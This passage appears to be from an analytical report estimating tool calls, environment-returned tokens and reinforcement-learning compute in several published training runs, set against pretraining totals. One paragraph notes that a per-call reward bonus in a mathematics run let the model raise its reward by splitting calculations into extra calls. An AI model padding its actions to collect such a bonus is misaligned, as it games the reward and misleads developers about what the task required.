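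Each step used 64 problems with 8 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. Up to the last change of the limit, the model therefore made between

320 × 512 × 27 = 4.4 million calls

and

320 × 512 × 31 = 5.1 million calls.

Using the limits instead of the averages would give 10.1 million calls, about twice as many. The run presumably continued after step 320, and each additional 100 steps would add about 1.6 million calls. If the batch size of 64 refers to rollouts rather than problems, all these totals would be one-eighth as large, but that reading seems less likely.

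In Amazon's search stage, the model also typically makes far fewer calls than the limit allows. It answers questions that require several web searches and can make up to 100 calls per rollout in training and 200 in evaluation. The median successful rollout used about 25. During training, the 90th percentile among successful rollouts rose from 40 calls to 54.5, while the median hardly changed.

### Estimates where no average is published

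The length of a rollout gives a rough idea of the number of calls. Rollouts in the mathematics run averaged 24,000 tokens with 27 calls and 30,000 tokens with 31 calls, or 890 to 970 tokens per call. Amazon's successful searches had a median length of 33,000 to 42,000 tokens, or about 1,300 to 1,700 per call. NVIDIA's recorded agent sessions, described earlier, contain one call per 1,300 tokens. The tasks are quite different, and some of the figures include the replies, but it's still reasonable to expect one call for every 900 to 1,700 tokens of an agentic rollout.

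Amazon's first agentic stage trained the model to use tools that read and change a database. It ran 3,072 rollouts per step for 68 steps:

3,072 × 68 = 208,896 rollouts.

The average rollout grew from about 14,000 tokens to 16,500, which suggests 8 to 18 calls per rollout. The prompt lists every available tool, about 35 per environment, and this list may take up several thousand of those tokens, so 5 calls is a safer low estimate. At 5 to 18 calls per rollout, the stage has 1.0 to 3.8 million actions.

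The search stage is smaller, with 512 rollouts per step for 40 steps, or 20,480 rollouts. If rollouts average 20 to 40 calls each, that makes 0.4 to 0.8 million actions. The average over all rollouts is probably above the median of 25, because a few searches are very long and, for most of the run, long searches usually failed.

The coding stage is the hardest of Amazon's three to estimate. Chang and colleagues report about 4,000 tasks and tens to hundreds of tool calls per attempt, with one shell command per call. They also describe the stage as a short run whose length depended on the available computing power. If the model attempted every task 16 times, as it did each question in the search stage, and made 20 to 100 calls per attempt, its 64,000 attempts would contain 1.3 to 6.4 million actions. Across all three stages, the model would then have taken roughly 3 to 11 million actions.

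Microsoft's run was much larger, but the mean number of calls has to come from an indirect clue. To avoid processing the whole session again at every turn, the server keeps its results for text it has already seen, and Microsoft AI reports that 97 to 98% of the input in its multi-turn training was already stored. That percentage depends on how many turns a session has. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the input over *n* turns adds up to

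1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

units, of which only *n* are new. The new share is then 2/(n + 1), and a new share of 2 to 3% corresponds to 66 to 99 turns.

This estimate is too high for an average rollout. The server has already processed what the model wrote, so perhaps only half of the added text is new, which lowers the estimate to 32 to 49 turns. Long sessions also count the most toward the percentage because they send the most input. But servers sometimes discard stored results, so the real number of turns could be larger than the percentage suggests. An average of 20 to 50 calls seems fair and fits the other runs.

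The number of agentic rollouts is uncertain as well. The batch settings given earlier suggest 7,040 to 12,000 rollouts per step, but some of these were attempts at problems without tools. If agentic tasks made up between a quarter and three-quarters of the rollouts, 1,000 steps would produce

1,000 × 7,040 × 0.25 × 20 = 35 million actions

at the low end and

1,000 × 12,000 × 0.75 × 50 = 450 million

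at the high end. These figures apply to the later part of the climb. At the initial limit of 8,000 tokens, a rollout has room for only 5 to 9 calls. A climb with 3,000 steps at the longer limits would contain about 0.1 to 1.4 billion actions.

The table below lists the estimates. As before, P means published and I means inferred, but here P also includes products of published figures. The last column assumes 50 to 200 action tokens per call. A command that runs a test suite may need only 15 tokens, but a file edit or a mathematical script can take several hundred.

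| Run | Agentic rollouts | Calls per rollout | Actions | Action tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0 (P) | 0 (P) | 0 (P) | 0 |
| AgentMath, first 320 steps | 163,840 (P) | 27–31 (P) | 4.4–5.1 million (P) | 0.2–1.0 billion (I) |
| Rufus-Air, database tools | 208,896 (P) | 5–18 (I) | 1.0–3.8 million (I) | 0.05–0.75 billion (I) |
| Rufus-Air, coding | 64,000 (I) | 20–100 (I) | 1.3–6.4 million (I) | 0.06–1.3 billion (I) |
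| Rufus-Air, search | 20,480 (P) | 20–40 (I) | 0.4–0.8 million (I) | 0.02–0.16 billion (I) |
| MAI-Thinking-1 agentic specialist, per 1,000 later steps | 1.8–9.0 million (I) | 20–50 (I) | 35–450 million (I) | 1.8–90 billion (I) |

Including the rollouts that the system later discarded would raise Microsoft's figure, perhaps by half or more.

### Actions against pretraining

Actions account for very few tokens compared with pretraining. The action tokens in the mathematics run equal 0.001 to 0.004% of a pretraining corpus of 25 trillion tokens, and those in Amazon's three agentic stages equal 0.0005 to 0.009%. For Microsoft's specialist, each 1,000 steps add action tokens equal to 0.005 to 0.27% of the 33.55 trillion tokens used in pretraining and mid-training. Action tokens are a small part of even the agentic runs, because most of a rollout is reasoning and environment output.

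Comparing token counts somewhat understates the actions, because a 15-token command can start a program that runs for minutes, while 15 tokens of a web page are only part of a sentence. It may be better to compare the number of actions with the number of documents in the pretraining corpus. Microsoft AI's filters kept 4.6 billion English pages from its own crawl and 2.8 billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. If these 7.4 billion pages account for the 8.1 trillion unique tokens of general web text, the average page has about 1,100 tokens. At that length, all the text used in pretraining and mid-training would amount to 31 billion documents, and the 35 to 450 million actions would be 0.1 to 1.5% of that number. A direct count would give fewer documents, and therefore a higher share, because books and PDFs are much longer than web pages.

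The share is 5 to 22 times larger when the unit is documents instead of tokens. Even then, there are at most one or two actions per hundred documents for every 1,000 steps.

It is more informative to compare the model's actions with the actions of others that it reads about. About 4.5 trillion tokens of Microsoft's unique code data are *commits*, each of which records one change a programmer made to a repository. Each example contains the affected files as they were before the change, followed by the change itself. If an example averages 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, the corpus contains between 225 and 900 million commits. The model could take as many actions itself over a few thousand steps. However, a commit is usually a finished piece of work that took its author many commands, and it doesn't include what the computer printed along the way.

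For smaller runs, reading about actions clearly outweighs taking them. Before reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 316,000 worked solutions with an average of 8.3 tool calls each, and went through them six times:

316,000 × 8.3 × 6 = 15.7 million recorded calls.

The model then made 4.4 to 5.1 million calls of its own in the first 320 steps of reinforcement learning, about a third as many. Amazon's supervised fine-tuning data included 4.1 million examples of agent work by other models. The checkpoint that went on to reinforcement learning had seen this data about 1.6 times, or 6.6 million examples counting repeats, and the model then produced roughly 290,000 agentic rollouts of its own. These counts are only loosely comparable, because one long session can supply several fine-tuning examples. Even so, comparing a model's own actions with the agent work in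 its fine-tuning data is more useful than comparing them with web text for judging whether it learned to use tools by acting or by reading.

### What counts as one action

So far, we have counted each executed tool call as one action. Developers are most likely to publish this count, but it depends on how the tools work and how the model uses them.

A model may need to find which of 100 inputs make a function fail. It can run the function 100 times with separate commands, or write a script that loops over all 100 inputs and prints the results. The computer does the same work either way, but the first method counts as 100 actions and the second as one. Similarly, a single command to run a test suite may execute hundreds of tests.

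Calls can outnumber turns, because some systems let a model make several calls in one turn. Microsoft AI rewards its model for doing this where possible in general tool use. A model that looks up three customers at once makes three calls, but it has to choose all three before seeing any reply. If it looked them up one after another, it could use the first result to choose the second lookup.

A hypothetical rollout has 20 turns. In 17 of them the model makes one call, in two it makes four calls in parallel, and in one it runs a script that performs 100 operations.

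| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Turns with at least one call | 20 |
| Tool calls | 17 + 8 + 1 = 26 |
| Operations | 17 + 8 + 100 = 125 |

The difference between turns and calls is usually modest, but counting operations can change the total by orders of magnitude. If one in ten scripts in the mathematics run looped over 100 cases, its 4.4 to 5.1 million calls would contain 48 to 55 million operations, a total 11 times larger for the same training.

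Turns seem the best unit for judging how often a model could learn from one result before choosing what to try next. A script with 100 operations may yield as much information as 100 commands, but the model planned the whole script in advance. Operations are more useful for estimating how much evidence was available to the model, although the output may summarise it in a single line. Tool calls fall between the two, and in software tasks their number is probably close to the number of turns, because the model tends to inspect one thing before deciding on the next. The estimate for Microsoft's run counts turns, because it is based on how sessions grow, so counting parallel calls separately would raise the number of actions somewhat.

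The reward also affects how many calls a model makes. In the mathematics run, a correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus for using code:

bonus = min(1, 0.1 + 0.01 × number of calls).

A correct solution with 27 calls therefore received a reward of 1.37, and one with 31 calls received 1.41, so the model could increase its reward by splitting one calculation into several. Luo and colleagues link the growth in calls to better multi-step reasoning, and accuracy did rise too, but the bonus may account for part of the growth in calls. Amazon's search stage gave a positive reward only if the model made at least two successful calls, which discouraged answers from memory but didn't reward calls beyond the second. Microsoft AI discouraged duplicate calls in general tool use. Because of these different incentives, two runs with the same number of calls may differ in how many the model needed.

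A stricter definition would count only calls that change something. Editing a file or adding a record to a database sets a variable in the sense discussed at the start, while displaying a file or searching the web changes nothing. This definition would exclude nearly all of the search stage's 0.4 to 0.8 million actions, since the model only chose what to look at. Running a test after an edit would still matter, because it reveals the effect of the change. But the number of changes alone is a poor measure of how well a model experiments. In Microsoft AI's examples from its agentic climb, weaker versions of the model made many small edits and did only basic checks, while stronger ones read more of the repository before changing anything and regularly ran unit tests.

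## How much does the environment send back?

Commands are usually short, but the replies to them can be very long. Over a whole training run, the environment returns

observation tokens = actions × mean reply length after truncation

In the rollout that repaired the averaging function, the environment returned 600 tokens in response to three actions, an average of 200 per reply. Replies in real software tasks seem to average several times that length and vary enormously.

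### What the replies contain

A shell command returns whatever the program printed, including its error messages. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment that also returns an exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded, and a warning if the model formatted its command wrongly.

The length of a command is a poor predictor of the length of the reply. A successful edit returns a line of confirmation, while a command to display a file returns the whole file. In an example from *CWM* (2025), a paper on a coding model from Meta, the model compiles a program, runs it on a handful of inputs and gets back a few words, each YES or NO. By contrast, *AttnCompress* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that opened one file of Django, a widely used web framework, and received about 15 lines it needed and more than 700 it didn't.

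Search tools return lists of results or passages from documents. People wrote this text for other people, so it closely resembles pretraining text. The main difference is that the model chose the query. Structured tools return records, such as a customer's bookings or a warehouse's stock. Microsoft AI fills the databases behind its synthetic services with generated entries, so the model can't have read those records in pretraining, though it will have seen many with a similar form.

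### Caps, summaries and context limits

The formula uses the length after truncation because the model only receives what the surrounding program passes on. Trae Agent, an open-source coding agent, cuts tool replies to a fixed size, for instance 16 kilobytes, which is about 4,100 tokens at four characters per token. Suppose nine replies have 500 tokens each and the tenth is a log of 40,000 tokens. The mean is 4,450 tokens without the cap and 860 with it, so averaging the untruncated replies could overestimate what the model read by a factor of five.

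Other methods shorten the history after the model has read it. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them in SWE-agent, another coding agent. *Observation masking* replaces every reply older than ten turns with a short placeholder. The other method has a language model summarise 21 turns at a time and leaves the latest ten intact. Both methods only reduce how often the model rereads a reply. They don't reduce the number of observation tokens as counted here, because the model has already received each reply once.

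Masking old replies may increase the number of tokens the environment sends back. In the AttnCompress experiments, masking all but the latest replies cut the total input per task by 44%, but the average number of steps rose from 46 to 63. An agent that has lost the contents of a file has to open it again, so the environment sends the same contents twice.

A context limit restricts the length of the whole rollout. CWM's software training allowed up to 128 turns in a context of 131,072 tokens, so a rollout that used every turn could average at most 1,024 tokens per turn for reasoning, command and reply together. The limits in *ECHO*, 16 turns and about 16,000 tokens, give nearly the same maximum average. Because Microsoft AI's loop never drops earlier text, a few very long replies can use up the room for further actions.

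### New tokens and re-read tokens

Because the model receives the whole session again at every turn, input totals can count the same observation dozens of times.

Suppose a rollout has 40 turns, and in each one the model writes 300 tokens and receives a reply of 1,000. It writes

40 × 300 = 12,000 tokens

and receives

40 × 1,000 = 40,000 new observation tokens.

Leaving aside the task description, the input is empty at the first turn, 1,300 tokens at the second, 2,600 at the third, and so on. Over the whole rollout it adds up to

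1,300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 1,300 × 780 = 1,014,000 tokens.

This is 25 times the amount that the environment returned. With 80 turns, the new observations would double to 80,000, but the input would quadruple to 4.1 million. In general, if each turn adds *g* generated tokens and *r* reply tokens, then after *n* turns

new observations = *n* × *r*

total input = (*g* + *r*) × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The new observations grow in proportion to the number of turns, and the input grows roughly with its square.

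Real agents show the same pattern. Without compression, the agents in the AttnCompress experiments averaged 1.118 million input tokens and 7,730 output tokens per task, over 46 steps. Most of that input was text the model had already read, and some of it was text the model had written itself, so the input's share of the total, more than 99%, overstates how much of the text came from the environment.

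Stored results, such as those Microsoft AI's server keeps, reduce the computation needed for this re-reading but not necessarily the reported total, so it helps when a paper counts stored input separately. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) gives both the sum of all input tokens over a session and the share that came from storage. The paper's agent also converts older replies into a compact form one-sixteenth as long, so a 1,600-token reply then takes up 100 positions in the model's context. It still counts here as a 1,600-token observation, because that is what the environment returned.

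### Measured shares

Lindenbauer and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of the observation share. They evaluated a finished model, GPT-4.1-mini, by running it in SWE-agent three times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller collection of real software faults. In these 150 rollouts, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, and the model's reasoning and commands made up the rest.

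Zeng and colleagues' AttnCompress figures also come from evaluation. The team ran Trae Agent with three models (Gemini 3 Flash and two Qwen3 models) on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Observations made up 62.6% of the tokens, actions 24.8%, reasoning 8.6% and the task description 4%. The experiment included 600 rollouts with the full history and another 4,200 with various forms of compression, and it's unclear which the percentages cover.

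The totals suggest a higher share for the uncompressed rollouts. If the model wrote 7,730 tokens and these were 33.4% of the session (actions plus reasoning), the whole session had about 23,100 tokens. Even if all of that text had been present from the first step, 46 steps would have produced only 1.06 million input tokens, less than the 1.118 million reported. A better fit comes from the formula above. Assume a task description of 2,000 tokens and *c* new tokens per step:

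46 × 2,000 + *c* × (46 × 45)/2 = 1,118,000

This gives *c* ≈ 990. The model wrote 168 of those tokens, which leaves about 820 for the reply. Observations would then make up 80% of the session, close to Lindenbauer and colleagues' figure. The estimate is probably a little high, because long rollouts and large early replies contribute disproportionately to the average input.

Newer systems seem to follow the same pattern. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined sessions from real users of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and other systems, and found that observations were consistently the largest part of the accumulated context.

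The best available figure for web search is indirect. TrajLong kept 9.8% of the tokens in recorded search sessions and 22.5% of those in coding sessions as prediction targets, so observations can make up at most about 90% and 78% of those sessions. The share could be lower because the excluded text may also contain instructions and other material that no tool returned.

None of these measurements was made during reinforcement learning, and the shares may not carry over. A model that reasons at length before each command will have a lower observation share even if the replies are the same. After reinforcement learning, Shrivastava and colleagues' version of Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 43,200 tokens over 24.3 turns on a test of terminal work, or about 1,780 per turn. That is more than ten times what the agents in the AttnCompress experiments wrote. With replies of 820 tokens, observations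 would be only

820 / (820 + 1,780) = 32%

of the text added at each turn. The length of a reply should therefore carry over from evaluation to training better than the share does, as long as the tools and tasks are similar.

Even reply lengths can't be carried over from one tool to a very different one. In Luo and colleagues' mathematics run, rollouts had about 900 tokens per interpreter call. If 84% of those tokens were observations, the interpreter would have printed about 750 tokens per call, which seems far too many for calculations that often end in a single number.

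### Totals for documented runs

Amazon's search stage is a good place to apply a share, because both the number of rollouts and their typical length are known. Multiplying the two by the 90% upper bound gives

20,480 × 33,000 × 0.9 = 0.6 billion

20,480 × 42,000 × 0.9 = 0.8 billion

observation tokens. Relative to a pretraining corpus of 25 trillion, this is 0.002 to 0.003%.

Amazon's coding stage produced an estimated 1.1 to 5.2 billion observation tokens, based on 1.3 to 6.4 million actions and a mean reply of 820 tokens. There is no comparable measurement for the stage that used database tools, but all its text, including the task descriptions, comes to at most 3.4 billion tokens (208,896 rollouts × 16,500 tokens), so its observations must total less than that. The three stages together produced roughly 2 to 9 billion observation tokens, or at most 0.04% of the corpus.

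Microsoft AI's agentic climb is larger, and the estimate can be made in two ways. At 820 tokens per reply, the 35 to 450 million actions per 1,000 later steps would bring back

35 million × 820 = 29 billion

450 million × 820 = 369 billion

tokens. The other approach starts from the earlier estimate that 1,000 steps at the 128k limit use 200 to 400 billion tokens in total. If half of these belong to agentic rollouts, and observations make up 63 to 84% of those rollouts, the result is

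200 billion × 0.5 × 0.63 = 63 billion

400 billion × 0.5 × 0.84 = 168 billion.

The narrower range seems more believable, because 369 billion observation tokens would take up nearly all the text in the larger estimate and leave little room for the model's own writing or for tasks without tools. The agentic model therefore probably received about 60 to 170 billion observation tokens per 1,000 steps at this limit, or 0.2 to 0.5% of the 33.55 trillion tokens of pretraining and mid-training.

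The *ECHO* experiments allow an upper limit that doesn't depend on reply lengths at all. Each model trained for 500 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task:

500 × 16 × 16 = 128,000 rollouts.

Each rollout had about 16,000 tokens of context, so the run contained at most 2.1 billion tokens of any kind. Alibaba had pretrained the underlying Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the Qwen3 technical report of 2025.

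All the totals in the following table are inferred.

| Run | Observation tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air, search | 0.6–0.8 billion | 0.002–0.003% of 25 trillion |
| Rufus-Air, coding | 1.1–5.2 billion | 0.004–0.02% of 25 trillion |
| Rufus-Air, database tools | under 3.4 billion | under 0.014% of 25 trillion |
| *ECHO*, one model | under 2.1 billion | under 0.006% of 36 trillion |
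| MAI-Thinking-1 agentic specialist, per 1,000 steps at the 128k limit | 63–168 billion | 0.2–0.5% of 33.55 trillion |

These totals are small compared with pretraining, and can also be small compared with the recorded observations in mid-training data. CWM was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and mid-trained on another 5 trillion. About 30% of the mid-training mix, or 1.5 trillion tokens, was data specific to the project, mainly recorded agent sessions and step-by-step traces of running Python programs. To read as much text in its own software rollouts, CWM would have needed more than 11 million rollouts that each filled its 131,072-token context. That is about 900 rollouts for each of the 12,600 distinct tasks in its software training set.

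### How much of a reply is news?

A token count gives every observation token equal weight, but a model can often predict much of a reply before it arrives. If it opens a well-known library file, it may have seen many copies of that file in pretraining. If it displays a file it has just written, the text is already in its context. In the rollout with the averaging function, the layout of the test report was probably familiar too, and the new information was that the tests ended in a division-by-zero error.

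Shrivastava and colleagues measured this kind of predictability. They took 2,168 terminal sessions recorded with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and had smaller Qwen3 models assign probabilities to each token of the terminal's replies. Before any reinforcement learning, the average of −ln(probability), known as *cross-entropy*, was between 0.24 and 0.46 per token, depending on the model and the tasks. This corresponds to a typical probability of 63 to 79% for the token that actually came next. These were fairly small models from 2025, and larger ones would presumably predict the replies better.

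The average probably conceals a very uneven distribution. Suppose a reply has 400 tokens, and the model gives 380 of them a probability of 0.98 and the other 20 a probability of 0.01. The mean cross-entropy is

(380 × 0.020 + 20 × 4.605) / 400 = 0.25,

close to the lowest measured value. In this invented case, 5% of the tokens account for 92% of the surprise. If the same proportion held for the 40-turn rollout above, about 2,000 of its 40,000 observation tokens would be real news.

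Whether a token gives the model new information also depends on how far training has progressed. The formatting warnings in Shrivastava and colleagues' environment follow fixed rules, and the models had memorised them within about 60 training steps. File names, test failures and other real program output remained informative throughout the run.

A token that is hard to predict isn't always worth learning from. A randomly generated identifier is almost impossible to predict, but learning to predict it would teach a model nothing about how software behaves. The training method in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) drops observation tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and it limits the influence of very improbable ones because many of them are noise. An unpredictable identifier can still be essential to the task. *In-Model Context Compression with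 Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a later command may have to repeat a path or checksum exactly, and that one wrong character can make the command fail.

Counting only informative observation tokens would therefore give much lower totals than those in the table. But pretraining text also contains many predictable words and repeated passages, so a fair comparison would have to reduce both counts. The reduction may well be larger for terminal output, since so much of it consists of standard formats and copies of existing files.

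## What do frontier developers' compute shares imply in tokens?

The developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish batch sizes, step counts or rollout lengths, but they are more willing to describe how much compute they used for reinforcement learning, usually relative to pretraining or to an earlier model. xAI's model announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Grok 4 probably generated at most three quarters as many tokens in reinforcement learning as it processed in pretraining, and possibly only a twentieth as many, depending on whether "scale" refers to arithmetic or to time on the chips.

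### From arithmetic to tokens

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this *forward pass* costs 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which costs about 4 more. Pretraining therefore takes

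6 × active parameters × tokens.

For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its own scaling formulas, so the simple rule seems good enough here.

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates each token, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. The finished rollout then goes through the model forwards and backwards for the update, which takes the usual 6, for a total of 8. Some developers also run the rollout through a *reference model*, an earlier copy used to keep the new one from changing too quickly. This adds 2, for a total of 10. An observation token takes about as much compute as a generated one, because the model has to process it before continuing and again during the update.

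For the same model, then,

reinforcement learning tokens / pretraining tokens = compute share × 6/8, or × 6/10.

For the same number of FLOP, reinforcement learning covers 0.6 to 0.75 times as many tokens as pretraining. If a developer pretrained a model on 20 trillion tokens and then used another 20% of the pretraining compute for reinforcement learning, the rollouts would contain 2.4 to 3 trillion tokens.

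Reusing and discarding rollouts are common practices, and both lower the ratio. A developer who uses every rollout for two updates needs 2 + 6 + 6 = 14 FLOP per parameter for each token, which lowers the ratio from 0.75 to 0.43. If the model instead writes 1.4 tokens for each one that enters a single update, each token used in training takes 1.4 × 2 + 6 = 8.8 FLOP per parameter, and the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.68. The number of tokens written rises to 0.95 of the pretraining total, because a discarded token takes only 2 FLOP per parameter.

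Long rollouts have a larger effect. The model uses a mechanism called *attention* to compare each new token with the earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI calculated that when DeepSeek-V3 generates text, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, this happens only at about 50,000. At an average context of 50,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 would therefore use about 22 FLOP per active parameter to write one token, 2 for the parameters and 20 for attention. Adding 6 for the update gives 28, and the ratio drops to 0.21. The same context would lower Llama's ratio only to 0.6.

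DeepSeek has since changed its design to avoid most of this computation. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component picks out 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, and the main attention calculation uses only those. The small component still processes the whole context, but it takes much less compute. How much long sessions reduce the token count depends on the model's design, which closed developers seldom publish. The range of 0.6 to 0.75 is best treated as a ceiling for agentic training.

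### Arithmetic and chip time

Companies pay for chips by the hour, so they may well mean hours when they talk about compute. Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and a GPU hour is one GPU in use for an hour. The amount of arithmetic a GPU does in that hour depends on its *utilisation*, the fraction of its maximum speed that the program achieves.

Utilisation is much lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Pretraining processes all the tokens of a text at once, since the text already exists. A model that writes its own text has to generate one token at a time, so the chip spends much of its time fetching weights and stored context from memory. Chips can also sit idle while the last few long rollouts finish or, in agentic training, while test suites and web searches run.

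Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the training costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 23% for pretraining and 10% or 3% for reinforcement learning, so an hour of reinforcement learning would do between a seventh and a half as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining.

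A factor of five lies within this range. It also matches what xAI charged for Grok 4, $15 per million tokens written and $3 per million tokens read, although prices reflect more than chip time. If reinforcement learning as a whole uses the chips a fifth as well as pretraining does, equal GPU time means

0.75 / 5 = 0.15

or, with a reference model,

0.6 / 5 = 0.12

as many tokens.

The calculation above assumes that the factor of five applies to the entire process. If only the writing is five times less efficient and the updates are as efficient as pretraining, each token takes as much time as 2 × 5 + 6 = 16 FLOP per parameter would in pretraining. The ratio is then 6/16, or 0.375. It is hard to determine in theory which calculation is closer to the truth, but DeepSeek has published enough to test them.

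### A test on DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues report that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pretraining the base model took 2,664,000 GPU hours on the same type of chip. R1-Zero's training therefore used 3.8% as many GPU hours as pretraining.

The FLOP can be estimated from the 27 to 53 billion tokens that R1-Zero probably wrote. DeepSeek's system used a reference model, so the appropriate cost is 10 FLOP per active parameter:

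10 × 37 billion × 26.6 billion = 1.0 × 10²²

10 × 37 billion × 53.2 billion = 2.0 × 10²².

| Measure | R1-Zero | Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 101,000 | 2,664,000 | 3.8% |
| FLOP | 1.0–2.0 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3–0.6% |
| Tokens | 27–53 billion | 14.8 trillion | 0.2–0.4% |

The same run was thus nearly 4% of pretraining in GPU hours but about 0.2% in tokens. Each GPU hour covered 5.6 million tokens in pretraining and 260,000 to 530,000 in reinforcement learning. With equal GPU time, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would therefore have covered only 0.05 to 0.09 times as many tokens as pretraining, which is lower than either theoretical ratio above.

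The extra arithmetic per token explains only a factor of 1.7 (10/6), so low utilisation has to explain the remaining factor of 6 to 13. At 16-bit precision, an H800 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Pretraining achieved 35% of that peak, and R1-Zero achieved 2.7 to 5.5%. R1-Zero's true figure was probably somewhat higher, since the calculation leaves out attention. DeepSeek's system loaded the model to write rollouts, removed it from the chips' memory to score them with the reference model, and then loaded what it needed for the update, which may be part of the reason utilisation was low.

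These hours also set a limit on the arithmetic that doesn't depend on any assumption about rollout length. At full 16-bit speed, R1-Zero's chips could have done at most

101,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for this run before DeepSeek published the hours. Adding the 41,000 hours DeepSeek spent training DeepSeek-R1 raises the limit to only 5.1 × 10²³ for both runs. Even at the faster 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu use, 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, R1-Zero's hours allow at most 5.5 × 10²³. Epoch AI's figure must therefore be too high, which agrees with the corrected batch sizes discussed earlier.

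Epoch AI estimated that the run cost about $1 million, five times the $202,000 that the published hours come to at the same price of $2 per hour. The token estimate behind that figure was 40 to 80 times too high. The cost error was smaller because Epoch AI also assumed that the chips would work as efficiently as in pretraining. It considered a utilisation of around 5% unrealistic, but on the 8-bit basis it used, R1-Zero's utilisation appears to have been only 2 to 4%. Anyone who estimates a token count from a training budget without allowing for such low utilisation will get far too many tokens.

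The hours can also be used to estimate the tokens for DeepSeek-R1, whose first stage of reinforcement learning has no published step count. If its 41,000 hours produced tokens at the same rate as R1-Zero's, the model generated 11 to 22 billion, or 0.07 to 0.15% of pretraining. This is about a third of the earlier estimate, which assumed the first stage was as long as R1-Zero's entire run. The last stage accounts for 4 to 9 billion of these tokens, so the first would have taken only about 2,500 steps.

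### DeepSeek's later models

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 GPU hours for all of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining), or 0.2% of the pretraining hours. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". Since DeepSeek normally calculates costs from GPU hours, this probably means more than 266,000 hours, over 50 times the earlier figure.

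At R1-Zero's rate, 266,000 GPU hours would produce 70 to 140 billion tokens. If the chips ran at a fifth of their pretraining efficiency, the total would be 180 to 220 billion. If DeepSeek's 10% refers to FLOP rather than GPU hours, it would be 0.9 to 1.1 trillion. The lower figures seem more likely, though the budget may have been well above 10% of pretraining compute.

The budget covers much more than one model's experience. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in six fields, including general agentic tasks, coding and search. It then fine-tuned the final model on examples written by the specialists, before training it for thousands of further steps by reinforcement learning. The released model therefore learned from many of the rollouts only by imitation, as MAI-Thinking-1 did.

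DeepSeek again trained specialists for DeepSeek-V4, but this time combined them through *on-policy distillation*, in which the combined model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that a specialist would have given each token. These attempts use compute and add to the generated tokens, but distillation doesn't require a task reward. If V4-Pro's post-training also used 10% as much compute as its pretraining on 33 trillion tokens, it would have involved 0.2 to 0.5 trillion tokens for a share of GPU time, or 2.0 to 2.5 trillion for a share of FLOP. Some of those tokens would come from distillation.

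### OpenAI and xAI

When OpenAI (2025) released o3 on 16 April 2025, it said it had scaled up reinforcement learning by "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", presumably relative to o1, its previous reasoning model. OpenAI doesn't compare either model's reinforcement learning compute with its pretraining compute, so o3's share depends on what o1's was. o3's reinforcement learning took about 10% of pretraining compute if o1's took 1%, and about 100% if o1's took 10%.

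Ten times the compute may have produced fewer than ten times as many rollouts, because OpenAI was also letting the model reason for longer. If the average rollout became three times as long, ten times as many tokens would make only 3.3 times as many rollouts. At least some of o3's rollouts contained actions, since it learned to use tools through reinforcement learning.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI could have kept increasing reinforcement learning while the pretraining total stayed the same. For GPT-5, it seems reasonable to consider reinforcement learning compute of 10 to 200% of pretraining compute. With 15 to 35 trillion pretraining tokens, roughly the range of the open models listed earlier, that could mean anything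 from 75 billion to more than 50 trillion reinforcement learning tokens. This range is so wide that it is almost useless, and much of the width comes from uncertainty about what "compute" means.

xAI made the strongest claim of the three. Its announcement of 9 July 2025 mentions a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and a reinforcement learning run that used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, a report for The Information, the comparison was with Grok 3. A chart in xAI's launch presentation also appeared to show equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Taken together, these statements suggest a share of about 100% for Grok 4 and 10% for Grok 3.

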